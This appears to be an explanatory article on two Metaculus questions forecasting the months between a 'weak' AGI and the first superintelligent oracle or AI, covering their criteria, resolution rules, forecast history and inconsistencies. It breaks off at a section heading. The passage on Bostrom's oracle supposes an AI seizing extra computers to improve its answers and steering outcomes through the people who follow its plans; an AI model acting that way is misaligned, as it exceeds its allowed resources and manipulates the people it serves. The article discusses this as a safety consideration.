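# Metaculus forecasts of the months from weak AGI to a superintelligent oracle or AI

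## The two questions and the weak AGI that starts the interval

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do a wide range of intellectual work about as well as people can, and superintelligence means one that does it far better. Researchers have long argued over takeoff speed, which is how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Governments and safety researchers will have almost no time to respond to what the new systems do if takeoff lasts days or months, but if it lasts decades, they can study many intermediate systems and correct mistakes along the way.

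Two questions on the forecasting website Metaculus quantify this dispute. Both are about how many months will pass between the first "weak" AGI, a single AI system that passes four set tests, and the first superintelligence. Their endpoints differ, but their nearly identical titles make them easy to mix up.

### How Metaculus makes a forecast

Metaculus is a platform where volunteers forecast future events and earn scores for accuracy. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded it. Any registered user may propose a question, and moderators help edit the questions and choose which to publish. Every question has written criteria, and Metaculus eventually uses them to rule on the answer, a ruling called the question's resolution. Users state their probabilities directly instead of buying and selling shares in an outcome, as traders do on a prediction market.

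Forecasters give a single percentage for a yes-or-no event, but for a quantity such as a number of months they enter a probability distribution, a curve that spreads 100% of the probability over the possible answers. A forecaster who sees two quite different futures can enter two curves and weight them, for example giving 60% to a curve that peaks around six months and 40% to one that peaks around ten years. Some questions also have open-ended ranges, which let forecasters put probability below the lowest value or above the highest.

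Metaculus then combines the individual forecasts into the community prediction by taking their median, giving recent forecasts more weight. The headline figure is the median of this combined forecast, meaning the community thinks the true value is equally likely to fall above or below it. Metaculus usually also shows the 25th and 75th percentiles, which enclose the middle half of the forecast.

The argument for trusting the combined figure is that individual errors tend to cancel. Metaculus says this holds only if the whole group doesn't share the same bias. That is hard to check for superintelligence, because no one has ever seen one arrive, whereas election forecasters can learn from a long record of similar events. The people who choose to forecast superintelligence may well have similar outlooks, too.

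### One oracle, one superintelligent AI

Matthew Barnett's question from May 2020, *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, ends the interval at the first superintelligent oracle, an AI that answers questions and does not act in the world itself. A December 2021 question by the user casens, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, ends it at the first superintelligent AI, which must match the best humans at any task that humans could do in 2021.

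| | Oracle question | Superintelligent-AI question |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus number | 4123 | 9062 |
| Author | Matthew Barnett | casens |
| Opened | May 2020 | 30 December 2021 |
| Range | about one day to 360 months | about one day to 600 months |
| Start of the interval | weak AGI | weak AGI |
| End of the interval | first superintelligent oracle | first superintelligent AI |

The upper limit is thirty years for the oracle question and fifty for the other. These limits matter because some forecasters expect a very slow takeoff. In late 2024, the community put 16.1% of its probability on the oracle question above the thirty-year limit. The question by casens accepts forecasts until 1 January 2150. Quoting a figure under the wrong question can mislead readers, since the two medians differed by about ten months in October 2025.

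### The four tests for weak AGI

A third question, number 3479, defines the event that starts both intervals. In January 2020 a user named Anthony posted this question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), inviting forecasts of when such a system would first become public. The introduction cites surveys in which experts' dates for general AI ranged from about 2040 to well past 2100, and the stated aim was to narrow that range.

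A copy of the criteria from March 2023, filed as Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), lists four things that the system must do:

1. pass reliably "a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize";
2. "score 90% or more on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge", for example the Winogrande data set;
3. reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of "a circa-2015-2020 standard SAT exam", working from images of the pages;
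4. learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen image alone, using the ordinary controls, and visit every one of its 24 rooms after practice that amounts to "less than 100 hours of real-time play".

In 2023 the third test also required the system's training data to contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Metaculus has since dropped that requirement, which makes the test easier to pass and easier to judge, because outsiders can rarely inspect a company's training data.

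A single "unified" system must pass all four tests. For example, such a system could explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or report its progress and identify objects while it plays the game. This requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of specialised programs behind a common interface.

### Which tests AI has passed

In February 2026 Wharton professor Ethan Mollick argued on X that only the Atari game was left. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT. This is about right as a description of what AI can do, but it reads the criteria loosely, and the looseness differs from test to test.

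The Loebner Prize was an annual chatbot contest that offered a silver medal for a program whose typed conversation judges could not tell from a person's. The organisers never awarded the medal, and the contest has since lapsed, so a medal can no longer settle the matter. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) closed in March 2025 with the resolution "Ambiguous". A broader question, Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, drew 791 forecasters and showed a community prediction of 60% after it had closed. The resolution of question 3479 depends on how somebody interprets the phrase "of the type".

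The best evidence for a pass is a 2025 experiment in which people tried to tell a human from a machine. According to a commenter on the prediction-market page *AGI When?*, they picked GPT-4.5, which had been instructed to act human, as the real person 73% of the time. A rate above 50% means that the judges found the machine more convincing than the people it competed with. But the conversations lasted five minutes, and an examiner with more time has more chances to detect a machine. Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025) relayed the observation that the achievement "barely made the news". The LessWrong post *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) had rated this the hardest of the four tests, arguing that it is the only one in which an opponent actively tries to make the system fail. If Mollick is right, AI passed this test before it passed the video game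 test.

A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that the reader can only resolve with common sense. In "the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the reader has to work out which object is too big. Mollick's choice of GPT-3 looks premature, because in OpenAI's own tests in 2020 it scored below 90% on both the original challenge and the harder Winogrande set. The error affects when models passed this test more than whether they have, since it would be surprising if the models of 2026, several generations later, still fell short.

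The case is stronger on the SAT. The criteria give 600 points as the 75th percentile in 2016, and OpenAI reported 700 out of 800 for GPT-4 in March 2023. (The "75% SAT performance" in the summary of Mollick's post is different from the 75th percentile.) A sceptic can still object that a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen old exam papers and their answers. Since the training-data clause was removed, that objection affects how to interpret the score but no longer whether it counts.

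The remaining task is Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 game in which the player explores an underground maze for keys and treasure. It is hard for learning programs because points are rare. A program that starts with random moves dies many times before it scores anything, so it gets little guidance on what to do better. The limit of 100 hours of play adds to the difficulty. At 60 frames a second, that is 21.6 million frames, while Agent57, a DeepMind program that beat a human baseline on 57 Atari games in 2020, trained on billions. Agent57 also could not hold a conversation or sit an exam. The blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* nonetheless treats weak AGI as reached "in spirit" in 2020 by GPT-3 and Agent57 together, with the question still open because no single system had learned this game within the limit.

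OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra brought the last test closer to being passed. The company began releasing the model on 3 September 2026, according to *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) by the programmer Simon Willison. The same month, the investor Joey Krug showed Astra playing Montezuma's Revenge but doubted that the run met the detailed criteria. A valid run has to cover all 24 rooms, take less than 100 hours and rely on the screen image alone. It is also unclear what "learn" means for a model that read walkthroughs of the game during training or practised on similar games first, because the criteria limit the hours of play but don't cover either case.

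Mollick's list also names three different models for three tests, which does not satisfy the unified-system rule. A newer model can very probably do what its predecessors did, but somebody has to show one system passing every test, or its developers have to say credibly that it can.

### Why the question stayed open

Metaculus still listed question 3479 as open in June 2026 and again in the second half of the year, when the median date was 3 September 2027. Neither interval had therefore officially begun, though AI systems had for some time had the abilities needed for at least three of the four tests.

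The resolution procedure helps to explain this. Under the rules in Our World in Data's copy, Metaculus resolves the question on a direct demonstration or a "confident credible statement" by a system's developers. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author decide by majority vote. The rules don't oblige a company to do anything, and an AI lab has little commercial reason to spend effort on a forty-year-old game or to certify that its model meets the question's terms. Without such an effort, the question can stay open long after a capable system exists.

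The rules also backdate the resolution to the day the system and its capabilities first became public, however late the panel decides. If the panel decided in 2028 that a system announced in 2026 had qualified, the interval would start in 2026. This only partly corrects for late recognition, because the capabilities must be public as well as the system. If a model could have learned the game in 2026 but nobody tested it on the game until 2028, the interval would arguably start in 2028.

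### Is weak AGI general?

A common objection is that the four tests do not measure general intelligence. All but the Turing test are narrow tasks, and it is much easier to train a system for particular narrow tasks than to build one that can handle whatever task it is given. The tests are also short, so an AI could pass all four and still be unable to complete a project that takes several weeks, as most skilled jobs require.

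Defenders of the question point to the unified-system rule. They argue that a conversation, a pronoun puzzle, a mathematics exam and a maze game have little in common, so a single system that handles all of them, and can talk about what it is doing, could presumably do much else. Critics reply that the rule forbids a patchwork of separate programs, but not training one neural network on exactly these four tasks. A company could take an existing language model and train it on SAT problems, Winograd sentences and Montezuma's Revenge. The result would be one network with one set of weights, unified by any ordinary reading, and possibly no better than before at anything else.

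The critics are right that the rule, as written, makes generality likely but doesn't guarantee it. This loophole has mattered less in practice than it could have, because the models that did well on the first three tests were broad systems used for many kinds of work, and no company is known to have built a system just to pass the four tests. The more awkward problem is that some forecasters may be predicting when the written criteria will be met and others when their own idea of AGI will be achieved, and the community prediction mixes the two.

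A low bar for weak AGI makes the interval longer than takeoff in the strict sense. If a system can qualify while it is still well short of human ability in most work, the interval includes the time AI then takes to reach human level as well as the time it takes to go beyond it.

### What a late start does to the interval

Each month of delay in the official start, by contrast, shortens the measured interval by one month. Suppose a system with all the required abilities exists at the beginning of 2026 and the first superintelligence arrives at the beginning of 2030. The interval is 48 months. If nobody demonstrates the Atari run until the beginning of 2028, the measured interval is only 24 months, even though AI has developed at the same pace.

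In the extreme case, no AI would be tested on the game until a superintelligence appeared. That system would presumably pass all four tests at once, and the interval would be almost zero. The result would look like an extremely fast takeoff, even if AI had improved steadily for a decade.

Forecasters can anticipate this, so it affects their predictions well before any resolution. In early 2023 the community expected weak AGI in January 2026, as The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported. By June 2026 its median date was June 2028. In a post that March, which Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) summarised, Mollick had remarked on the oddity that forecasters now expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT came out. Someone who expects weak AGI two years later because of the Atari game requirement, but keeps the same date for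 superintelligence, has to shorten the forecast interval by two years. A falling median on either interval question can therefore reflect a belief that AI will speed up after AGI, or only a belief that the weak AGI question will resolve late.

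## What counts as a superintelligent oracle or a superintelligent AI

The end of each interval is harder to define than the start. Four specific tests define weak AGI, but a superintelligence is supposed to be able to do almost anything, and no short list of tests can cover that.

### Bostrom's oracle

The word "oracle" comes from the debate about how to build a very capable AI safely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was apparently the first to suggest controlling an AI by limiting it to answering questions, according to *Oracle AI*, an entry by Pablo on the Effective Altruism Forum. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compares the oracle with a "genie", which carries out a command and then waits for the next one, and a "sovereign", which pursues broad goals in the world without waiting for commands. An oracle is appealing because people decide whether to act on its answers. They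 can check a proof or test a drug before they rely on it, and they can put the same question to several oracles and compare the answers.

Bostrom thought an oracle could still be dangerous. One designed only to give accurate answers might try to seize more computers to improve them, so he discussed designing an oracle to affect the world as little as possible except through truthful answers. Its owners could also misuse it. Other writers add that if an oracle picks its answers to bring about a certain outcome, it can do so through the people who follow its plans. Defenders reply that an oracle could instead report what it believes, whatever people then do about it.

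Oracles can also be narrow. Bostrom imagined a mathematics oracle that takes questions in a formal language and instantly solves almost any problem that the world's mathematicians could solve together in a century. He also counted the pocket calculator as a very narrow oracle for arithmetic. A forecasting question about oracles therefore has to specify how broad and how capable the system must be.

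Barnett's question has its own criteria for the oracle, but discussions of the forecast do not seem to quote them. Bostrom's idea of an oracle is a reasonable guide to what forecasters have in mind. But Metaculus will resolve the question by Barnett's wording, which could differ from Bostrom's idea in important ways, such as whether an AI that can also act in the world still counts as an oracle.

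### Any task, at the level of the best humans

The endpoint casens chose is easier to examine. It is a superintelligent AI (SAI) that matches the best humans at "any task humans can perform in 2021".

This bar is lower in one way than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains. An AI that only matched the best surgeon, the best novelist and so on would meet casens's definition. The bar is higher in other ways, because casens includes physical work and allows no exceptions, while Bostrom's definition covers only thinking and its "virtually" allows a few. Since nobody is the best in the world at more than a few things, an SAI would be far more capable than any one person.

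An SAI only has to match humans at tasks they could do in 2021. By 2030, people with AI assistants may be doing things that nobody could do in 2021, but the SAI doesn't have to match them at those tasks. It is less clear whether it has to equal the best performers of 2021 or the best at the time of the comparison, though the difference is probably small in most fields.

casens gives a list of examples, which is not meant to be complete. The AI has to reach the top ranks of professional e-sports and of physical sports. It has to prepare and serve food, give emotional and psychotherapeutic support, make scientific discoveries that could win a 2021 Nobel prize, create original art and entertainment, and design software and AI systems at a professional level. The question also carries a tag for RoboCup, a robot football competition whose organisers hope to beat the human world champions by the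 middle of the century.

Some of these are much easier to judge than others. Football is easier than psychotherapy, for example, because matches have scores and nobody ranks the world's psychotherapists. Researchers could test whether patients do better with an AI than with an average therapist, but this would not show that the AI equals the best one.

### Sub-agents and the seven-day rule

An SAI may design sub-agents, which are separate systems or robots for particular jobs, instead of doing everything itself. For example, it could design one robot that beats professional footballers and another that performs brain surgery, and neither robot has to be able to do the other's job. This is looser than the rule for weak AGI, which requires a unified system.

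A company might offer a team of specialised models behind one interface. A lead model qualifies if it designed and trained the specialists, but the team does not qualify if human engineers built them all, because no AI in it designed the others. Many real systems will fall in between, since engineers already use AI to help build new AI. A sensible test in such cases would be to remove the existing specialists and see whether the lead model can replace them.

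Under the definition, an AI counts as superintelligent if, in less than seven days, it "already has or can learn/invent the capacity to do any given task". casens added this rule because they expected that there might be no obvious moment when an improving AI becomes able to do everything.

The seven-day limit applies to acquiring the ability, and the task itself can take longer. For example, Ardem Patapoutian, who shared the 2021 Nobel Prize in medicine, and his colleagues found a touch sensor in cells by switching off 72 candidate genes one at a time. An AI could need months for similar work because cells take time to grow. It would still qualify if it acquired, within a week, the skill to plan and run the search.

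"Any given task" also seems to mean one task at a time. An AI that needed six days to learn each new skill would satisfy the rule from the beginning, even though it would take more than 16 years to learn a thousand skills one after another and might not suit an employer who needed them all at once.

During the week the AI must have internet access and about as much computing power and other resources as other AIs of its time. This condition is meant to ignore restrictions unrelated to ability. An AI is not disqualified because its laboratory keeps it offline for safety or, presumably, because a football league refuses to let robots play. But a model that could meet the deadline only with a hundred times the computing power of other AIs would not qualify.

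The definition is less clear about an AI that could design a champion robot footballer but couldn't get it built within a week. The sub-agent clause supports counting this AI, since it only has to be "capable of designing" the robot. But the seven-day rule requires the capacity to do the task, and a design alone doesn't provide that. If the AI finishes its design in March and a factory needs until November to build the team, the two readings give dates for the arrival of superintelligence that are eight months apart.

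The wording slightly favours counting the design alone, but few people would believe the design worked until the robots had won a match. This problem would mostly disappear if good robot bodies were already on sale by then, because the AI would only have to write the control software, which it could train in simulation.

### Who decides

If people disagree about whether weak AGI has arrived, a panel of three votes on it. The superintelligent-AI question has a strict definition, but it reportedly resolves "according to widespread media and historical consensus", which is a looser standard. Journalists might call a system superintelligent after a run of scientific discoveries, even if it couldn't do a simple physical task such as frying an egg.

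One critic concluded from this clause that the question does not require AI to be able to automate any jobs. A defender answered by quoting the definition, which covers every task that people could do in 2021. The defender has the better argument, because there would have been little reason to specify a week and ordinary resources if popular use of the word "superintelligence" were enough. The consensus is more plausibly there to establish whether and when an AI met the definition. Even so, a Metaculus moderator would have a difficult decision if hundreds of articles announced superintelligence.

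Consensus may also come late. Suppose an AI meets the definition in 2027, spends the next two years quietly doing harder and harder work, and only in 2030 do people agree that it had been superintelligent all along. Metaculus would resolve the question in 2030, but the reference to historical consensus suggests that it could date the arrival to 2027. The number of months would then be right despite the delay. The delay would matter more to anyone with money on a deadline, such as the end of 2028 in a bet offered by Vasco Grilo, in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*

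A commenter on that post, fergusq, warned against basing bets on Metaculus's definition of AGI, because its loose terms could make a question resolve wrongly or not at all. Grilo agreed but pointed out that the bet uses the question on superintelligent AI. This answers only part of the objection, because people could still disagree about the date of weak AGI, which starts the interval.

A secret system could also distort the interval. Weak AGI counts only from the day it becomes public, whereas casens asks when the first superintelligent AI is "created". If a laboratory built a superintelligence in private and announced it a year later, historians could date its creation to the day it was built, which would move the end of the interval a year earlier without moving the start. The end could even come before the start if the laboratory built its superintelligence before any weak AGI became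 public.

Neither question accepts a negative number of months, but in late 2024 forecasters put 2.1% of their probability below the one-day limit on the superintelligent-AI question and 3.7% on Barnett's question. Most of this probably comes from people who think one system might pass both thresholds at once.

Manifold, a prediction-market site, uses more openly subjective criteria. One of its markets is on whether six months or fewer will pass between AGI and superintelligence, and polls of the site's users decide when each has arrived. The monthly poll on weak AGI does not define AGI, specifying only that a "weak" system need not physically manipulate the world. According to the market's description, other markets use arbitrary criteria chosen by a single person. When the market opened, a third of poll respondents already thought weak AGI existed, and the trend pointed to a consensus by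 February 2025.

A poll can't be held up by a requirement about an old video game, as the Metaculus question has been. But voters may change their idea of AGI from one month to the next, in which case the poll partly measures what people mean by the word. The superintelligent-AI question is a compromise, since the public decides the answer using a written definition.

### Would an oracle come first?

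By late 2026 AI had proved famous open conjectures but still controlled robots unreliably. Such a system is not an SAI, because it can't match professional athletes or cooks and nobody has shown that it could learn to within a week. It is closer to an oracle, which doesn't have to do physical tasks. In mathematics it already looks something like the specialised oracle that Bostrom imagined, but to count as a general oracle it would have to be as strong in medicine, law and every other subject.

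An oracle in Bostrom's sense could skip several of the tasks that an SAI has to do:

| Task in the SAI definition | Could an oracle do it by answering questions? |
|---|---|
| Top-level e-sports | No, it would have to play in real time |
| Top-level physical sports | No |
| Preparing and serving food | No, though it could write the recipe |
| Emotional and psychotherapeutic support | Largely, through conversation |
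| Nobel-level science | Largely, if people run the experiments |
| Original art and entertainment | Partly: it could write a novel but not dance in a ballet |
| Software and AI design | Yes, if people run the code |

This suggests that the first oracle should arrive no later than the first SAI, because an SAI can do any task that people could do in 2021, including answering questions as well as the best experts.

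For Barnett's question, the argument needs two assumptions about his criteria. The first is that an AI that can also act still counts as an oracle. If it doesn't, developers might build systems that act first and a pure oracle later or never, since many customers would rather have the work done than get advice on how to do it. The second is that an oracle only has to match the best experts. If Barnett requires answers far better than any expert's, an SAI that only matches the best humans could arrive before any AI meets that standard.

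On Metaculus, Haifisch's question *Will an oracle superintelligence be developed before a general superintelligence?* had drawn 149 forecasters by autumn 2024, with a community prediction of 77% for the oracle. The plain average was 70.1%, so a minority must have been much more doubtful. If every general superintelligence also counted as an oracle, the only alternative to "oracle first" would be a tie. The remaining 23% suggests that some forecasters expected a tie or did not count a general superintelligence as an oracle. Forecasters on Barnett's question may be just as divided. The community median for that question is the shorter of the two, as one would expect if most of them think the oracle will come first.

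## How the forecasts moved and whether they are consistent

In September 2024 the Metaculus community's median forecast was 48 months from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI and 20.8 months from weak AGI to the first superintelligent oracle. Both medians appeared beside the user uganda's question on how long AGI might stay secret, *50 years after the first AGI becomes publicly known, how many hours*. By early 2026 the gap between the two medians had narrowed to less than six months.

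### Two medians that drew closer

The first table gives the forecasts on the superintelligent-AI question (9062). A dash means that no figure is known.

| Date | Median (months) | Middle half (months) | Forecasters | Probability above 600 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 48 | – | – | – |
| November 2024 | 42.2 | 12.1–142 | 283 | 10.7% |
| July 2025 | 29.9 | 8.2–120 | 320 | 12.1% |
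| Late October 2025 | 32.6–32.8 | 9.5–135 | 332 | – |
| Early 2026 | 34.5 | – | – | – |
| Between July and October 2026 | 28.1 | 8.5–117 | 357 | – |

The second gives those on the oracle question (4123).

| Date | Median (months) | Middle half (months) | Forecasters | Probability above 360 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 20.8 | – | – | – |
| November–December 2024 | 19.7 | 4.5–119 | 231 | 16.1% |
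| January 2025 | 20.9 | 5.3–115 | 231 | 15.6% |
| February–March 2025 | 19.1 | 5.0–98 | 233 | 14.6% |
| Late October 2025 | 22.4 | 5.0–159 | 240 | – |
| Early 2026 | 28.8 | – | – | – |

The median on casens's question had fallen to 42.2 months by November 2024 and was 29.9 the following July. It then rose to 34.5 before dropping to 28.1, the latest value on Metaculus. The median on Barnett's oracle question was 19.7 months in late 2024 and still close to 20 on the January 2025 page and on the page from February or March. It then rose by about half in a year.

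Metaculus does not make forecasters give reasons, so nobody can say with confidence what caused these moves. The figures count against a later official start for weak AGI as the explanation. A later start should shorten both intervals by the same amount, but the oracle interval grew between early 2025 and early 2026. The community also did not expect a later start when the superintelligent-AI median was falling fastest. Haifisch's question listed the expected date of weak AGI as April 2028 in September 2024, and two months later the expected date was October 2027, so forecasters moved the start earlier and also shortened the interval.

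All of these changes are small compared with the uncertainty. Every median in the first table lies well inside the middle half of every forecast there. The median fell from 42 months to 30 over eight months, but most of the probability hardly moved, so the fall doesn't mean that the community changed its mind about takeoff. The probability of an interval longer than fifty years even rose slightly over the same period, from 10.7% to 12.1%.

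Values from before autumn 2024 are rare. Scott Alexander cited 41 months in 2022, according to *Superintelligence*, an entry in an online index of his blog Astral Codex Ten, but the figure could be for either question. The LessWrong post *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* gave 25.82 months for the superintelligent-AI question, lower than any value in the table. A forum comment that probably dates from the winter of 2022–23 put superintelligence about ten months after AGI. If the comment referred to the oracle question, as seems likely, that question's median roughly doubled in the following two years. No value is known from the oracle question's first two years, and none from after early 2026.

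### How wide the forecast is

In the July 2025 forecast on the superintelligent-AI question, half of the probability lay between 8.15 and 120 months, or about eight months to ten years. The median alone does not show this wide spread.

A lognormal curve is a convenient way to fill in the rest of the forecast. It is a bell curve drawn on a scale where each step multiplies the number of months instead of adding to it. This suits a quantity that can't be negative and might be anything from days to decades. It also suits these three numbers, which are nearly symmetrical on that scale. The median is 3.7 times the lower quartile, and the upper quartile is 4.0 times the median.

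Two numbers fix the curve. The centre is the natural logarithm of the median, ln 29.9 ≈ 3.40. The spread, σ, follows from the quartiles, which in a bell curve lie 0.674σ on either side of the centre:

σ = (ln 120 − ln 8.15) / (2 × 0.674) ≈ 1.99

One σ therefore means multiplying or dividing by about 7.3 (e^1.99). About two thirds of the probability is within one σ of the centre, between four months and eighteen years.

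For an interval under 12 months, subtracting 3.40 from ln 12 ≈ 2.48 and dividing by 1.99 gives −0.46. About 32% of the area of a bell curve lies below that point, so the community gave superintelligence roughly a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year of weak AGI and a one-in-four chance of taking more than ten years.

The same method gives about 7% for an interval above 600 months (50 years). Forecasters put 12.1% there, so their upper tail is fatter than the curve's. Almost half of their probability above ten years is also above fifty years. Some forecasters may think that superintelligence is extremely hard, that governments will stop it, or that it will never arrive, but the question does not distinguish between these views. The forecasters' lower tail is also fatter, with 1.2% below one day, where the curve gives about 0.03%.

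In the July forecast, the community thought an interval of two to three years fairly unlikely. The median fell in that range largely because the community divided its probability between much faster and much slower takeoffs. "Metaculus expects superintelligence two and a half years after AGI" is therefore a poor summary of the forecast.

### The conflict with strong AGI

Metaculus also has a harder AGI question, number 5121, about when the first general AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced. According to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, this "strong" AGI must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges may send text, images and audio and try hard to unmask the machine. It must control a robot that assembles a detailed model car, a 1:8 Ferrari, from written instructions. It must also average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions compiled by the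 AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, and solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming test, with its first answer.

A superintelligent AI should be able to do all of this, because casens's definition covers every task people could do in 2021 and the strong AGI question only includes tasks that some humans can complete. The definitions differ slightly, because a superintelligent AI may hand a job to a sub-agent while strong AGI has to be one unified system. But an AI that can design any sub-agent could presumably design one that passes the four tests. Strong AGI should therefore arrive before superintelligent AI or at about the same time.

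In October 2025 the medians seemed to imply that superintelligence would arrive before strong AGI. The median date for weak AGI on casens's page was 27 September 2027. Adding the forecast gap of 32.6 months gives June 2030 for superintelligence, an AI that could match the best human at everything. But Anthony's page listed a median of June 2033, three years later, for strong AGI, an AI that could build a model car and pass some exams.

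The forecasts have conflicted at some times but not at others. Ånestrand's *Forecasting AGI* gives the February 2025 median for strong AGI as mid-2030, which is consistent with the superintelligence forecast from November 2024.

| Date of the forecasts | Weak AGI | Weak AGI plus the superintelligent-AI interval | Strong AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 (strong AGI: February 2025) | October 2027 | April 2031 | mid-2030 |
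| October 2025 | September 2027 | June 2030 | June 2033 |
| Between July and October 2026 | September 2027 | January 2030 | November 2030 |

In June 2026 the Metaculus forecast for strong AGI was still February 2033. Later that year it was for a date more than two years sooner, which cut the apparent conflict to about ten months. The strong AGI forecast has often moved this much. Its median was June 2036 in July 2022, July 2043 that September, and March 2038 some time later.

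### An earlier and larger gap

People noticed the problem years ago. In the forum exchange mentioned above, one participant asked how Metaculus could forecast eleven years between weak and strong AGI but about ten months between the first AGI and superintelligence. Another replied that Metaculus's answers were inconsistent, and that people had pointed this out at least twice before but nobody had corrected it.

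The exchange most likely took place between November 2022 and January 2023. The participant gave 2038 for strong AGI, which implies 2027 for weak AGI. At the end of October 2022 the medians were 2040 for strong AGI and 2028 for weak AGI, and by early 2023 the weak AGI median had fallen to January 2026. The strong AGI median may also have been 2038 at some point in the summer of 2022, so an earlier date is possible.

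The ten months probably came from Barnett's oracle question. It was originally about the months from "an AGI" to "the first superintelligence", which is how the participant put it, and its median has been lower than the other question's whenever both are known. If so, the forecasts did not strictly contradict each other, because an oracle could exist before any AI could assemble a model car. But it is hard to believe that engineers with a superintelligent adviser would need another ten years to build a robot that could do it.

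*Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* found a similar gap with the superintelligent-AI question. The forecast dates for weak and strong AGI were about 57 months apart, but the forecast interval from weak AGI to superintelligence was under 26 months. That interval should have been longer than 57 months, because casens's endpoint is much harder to reach than the strong AI in question 5121. The post treated the two endpoints as the same, which would require the intervals to be equal, so it understated the mismatch.

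### Medians do not add

The calculations so far have added one median to another, which can give the wrong answer. Suppose two waits are each equally likely to last 1, 2 or 30 months. The median of each is 2, so adding the medians gives 4. But in five of the nine equally likely combinations, at least one wait lasts 30 months, so the median of the total is 31.

Both AI forecasts have a long tail of late outcomes. Counting from late October 2025, weak AGI had a median of 23 months and a middle half of about 5 to 67 months. The interval from weak AGI to superintelligent AI had a median of 32.8 months and a middle half of 9.5 to 135. The medians add up to 56 months, but if both forecasts are roughly lognormal and independent, the median of the total is about 98 months. That would put superintelligent AI around the end of 2033, a few months after strong AGI, so the forecasts would not conflict.

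Independence is a strong assumption. A person who thinks AI research is harder than it looks will expect both a late weak AGI and a long interval after it. If a later weak AGI always meant a longer interval, the medians would add exactly and the full three-year conflict would return. A later date could also go with a shorter interval, since a delay in recognising weak AGI shortens the measured interval. Metaculus asks about the date and the interval separately, so the forecasts don't show how they depend on each other.

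The October 2025 numbers are therefore weaker evidence of a contradiction than they first appear, and the ten-month gap of late 2026 is weaker evidence still. The same argument does not reconcile the figures in the forum exchange, because long tails might explain a few of the ten missing years but hardly all of them.

### Different forecasters and different readings

Part of the remaining discrepancy could arise because the questions drew different groups of forecasters. By October 2025, about 1,800 people had forecast strong AGI, but only 332 had forecast the interval to superintelligent AI and 240 the interval to the oracle. If people who expect a fast takeoff are more likely to answer questions about takeoff, the medians can be inconsistent even when each forecaster's own answers are consistent.

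Corrections are also slow because few people forecast the intervals. The oracle question gained only nine forecasters between late 2024 and October 2025. When hundreds of people revise their date for strong AGI, many of them have no forecast on either interval to revise. This fits how the conflict has come and gone, since the strong AGI median moved by years while the interval medians moved by months.

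*Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* suggested that the pool of forecasters was too small and too weakly motivated to remove "arbitrage opportunities", or chances to profit from inconsistent prices. Traders on a prediction market would correct such an inconsistency by betting on it, but someone who notices one on Metaculus can only enter a forecast, which counts as one among hundreds.

The rules on public announcement explain much less. Strong AGI, like weak AGI, counts only once it is public, so a superintelligent AI built in secret could in principle come first. But on uganda's question, the median forecast from 60 forecasters was that the public would learn of AGI 1,207 hours, or about 50 days, after it came online. They gave only a 16.8% chance of a delay longer than 10,000 hours, or about fourteen months. A delay near the median could account for only a small part of a three-year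 gap.

It is harder to judge how many forecasters don't read the full criteria. Regular users say that people on Metaculus are used to checking how a question's criteria differ from its title, while others doubt that most forecasters on the AGI questions have read them. Even *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, which examines the definitions, expresses uncertainty about which version of weak AGI starts the interval. The robot tests are easy to miss. Someone who pictures superintelligence as a brilliant scientist on a screen will give a shorter interval than casens's definition justifies, because that definition also covers cooking and professional sport. The same person may read the strong AGI question, notice the model car and add several years for robotics.

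### Forecasts that close in 2150

Forecasters also have little reason to spend hours removing such errors. The superintelligent-AI question closes in 2150 and is scheduled to resolve in 2200. The oracle question closes in 2200 and resolves by 2300. Metaculus can resolve either one sooner if superintelligence arrives, so a forecaster who believes the median could have a score in the early 2030s, but one who expects a fifty-year takeoff will probably never see a score. Nobody will see one if superintelligence leads to human extinction, and users have joked about exploiting this on Metaculus's questions about existential risk.

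*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a 2022 tournament on existential risk that used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions. This method rewards forecasters for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say, so the organisers can pay them without waiting decades for the outcome. The tournament's superforecasters, who had excellent records on earlier questions, gave a median of 2060 for advanced AI, and its experts gave 2046. Metaculus's median for strong AGI was then 2040. AI progress since 2022 has favoured the earlier dates, so reciprocal scoring does not seem to have produced better forecasts in this case. One possible reason is that it rewards people for agreeing with other forecasters, who may all be wrong.

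Metaculus's good record on other questions is only limited reassurance about these forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that Metaculus and similar platforms have strong calibration on short-term, well-specified questions, meaning that events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The paper says it is unclear whether this carries over to distant, loosely defined events such as AGI.

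Metaculus has few old forecasts to check this against. One tally of its yes-or-no questions uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The community averaged 0.092 at resolution and 0.145 a year earlier, so its forecasts were still useful a year ahead. The average at resolution covered 1,710 questions, but only 57 had a forecast from three years ahead, and only eight had one from five years ahead.

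## How the forecasts are used in arguments about takeoff

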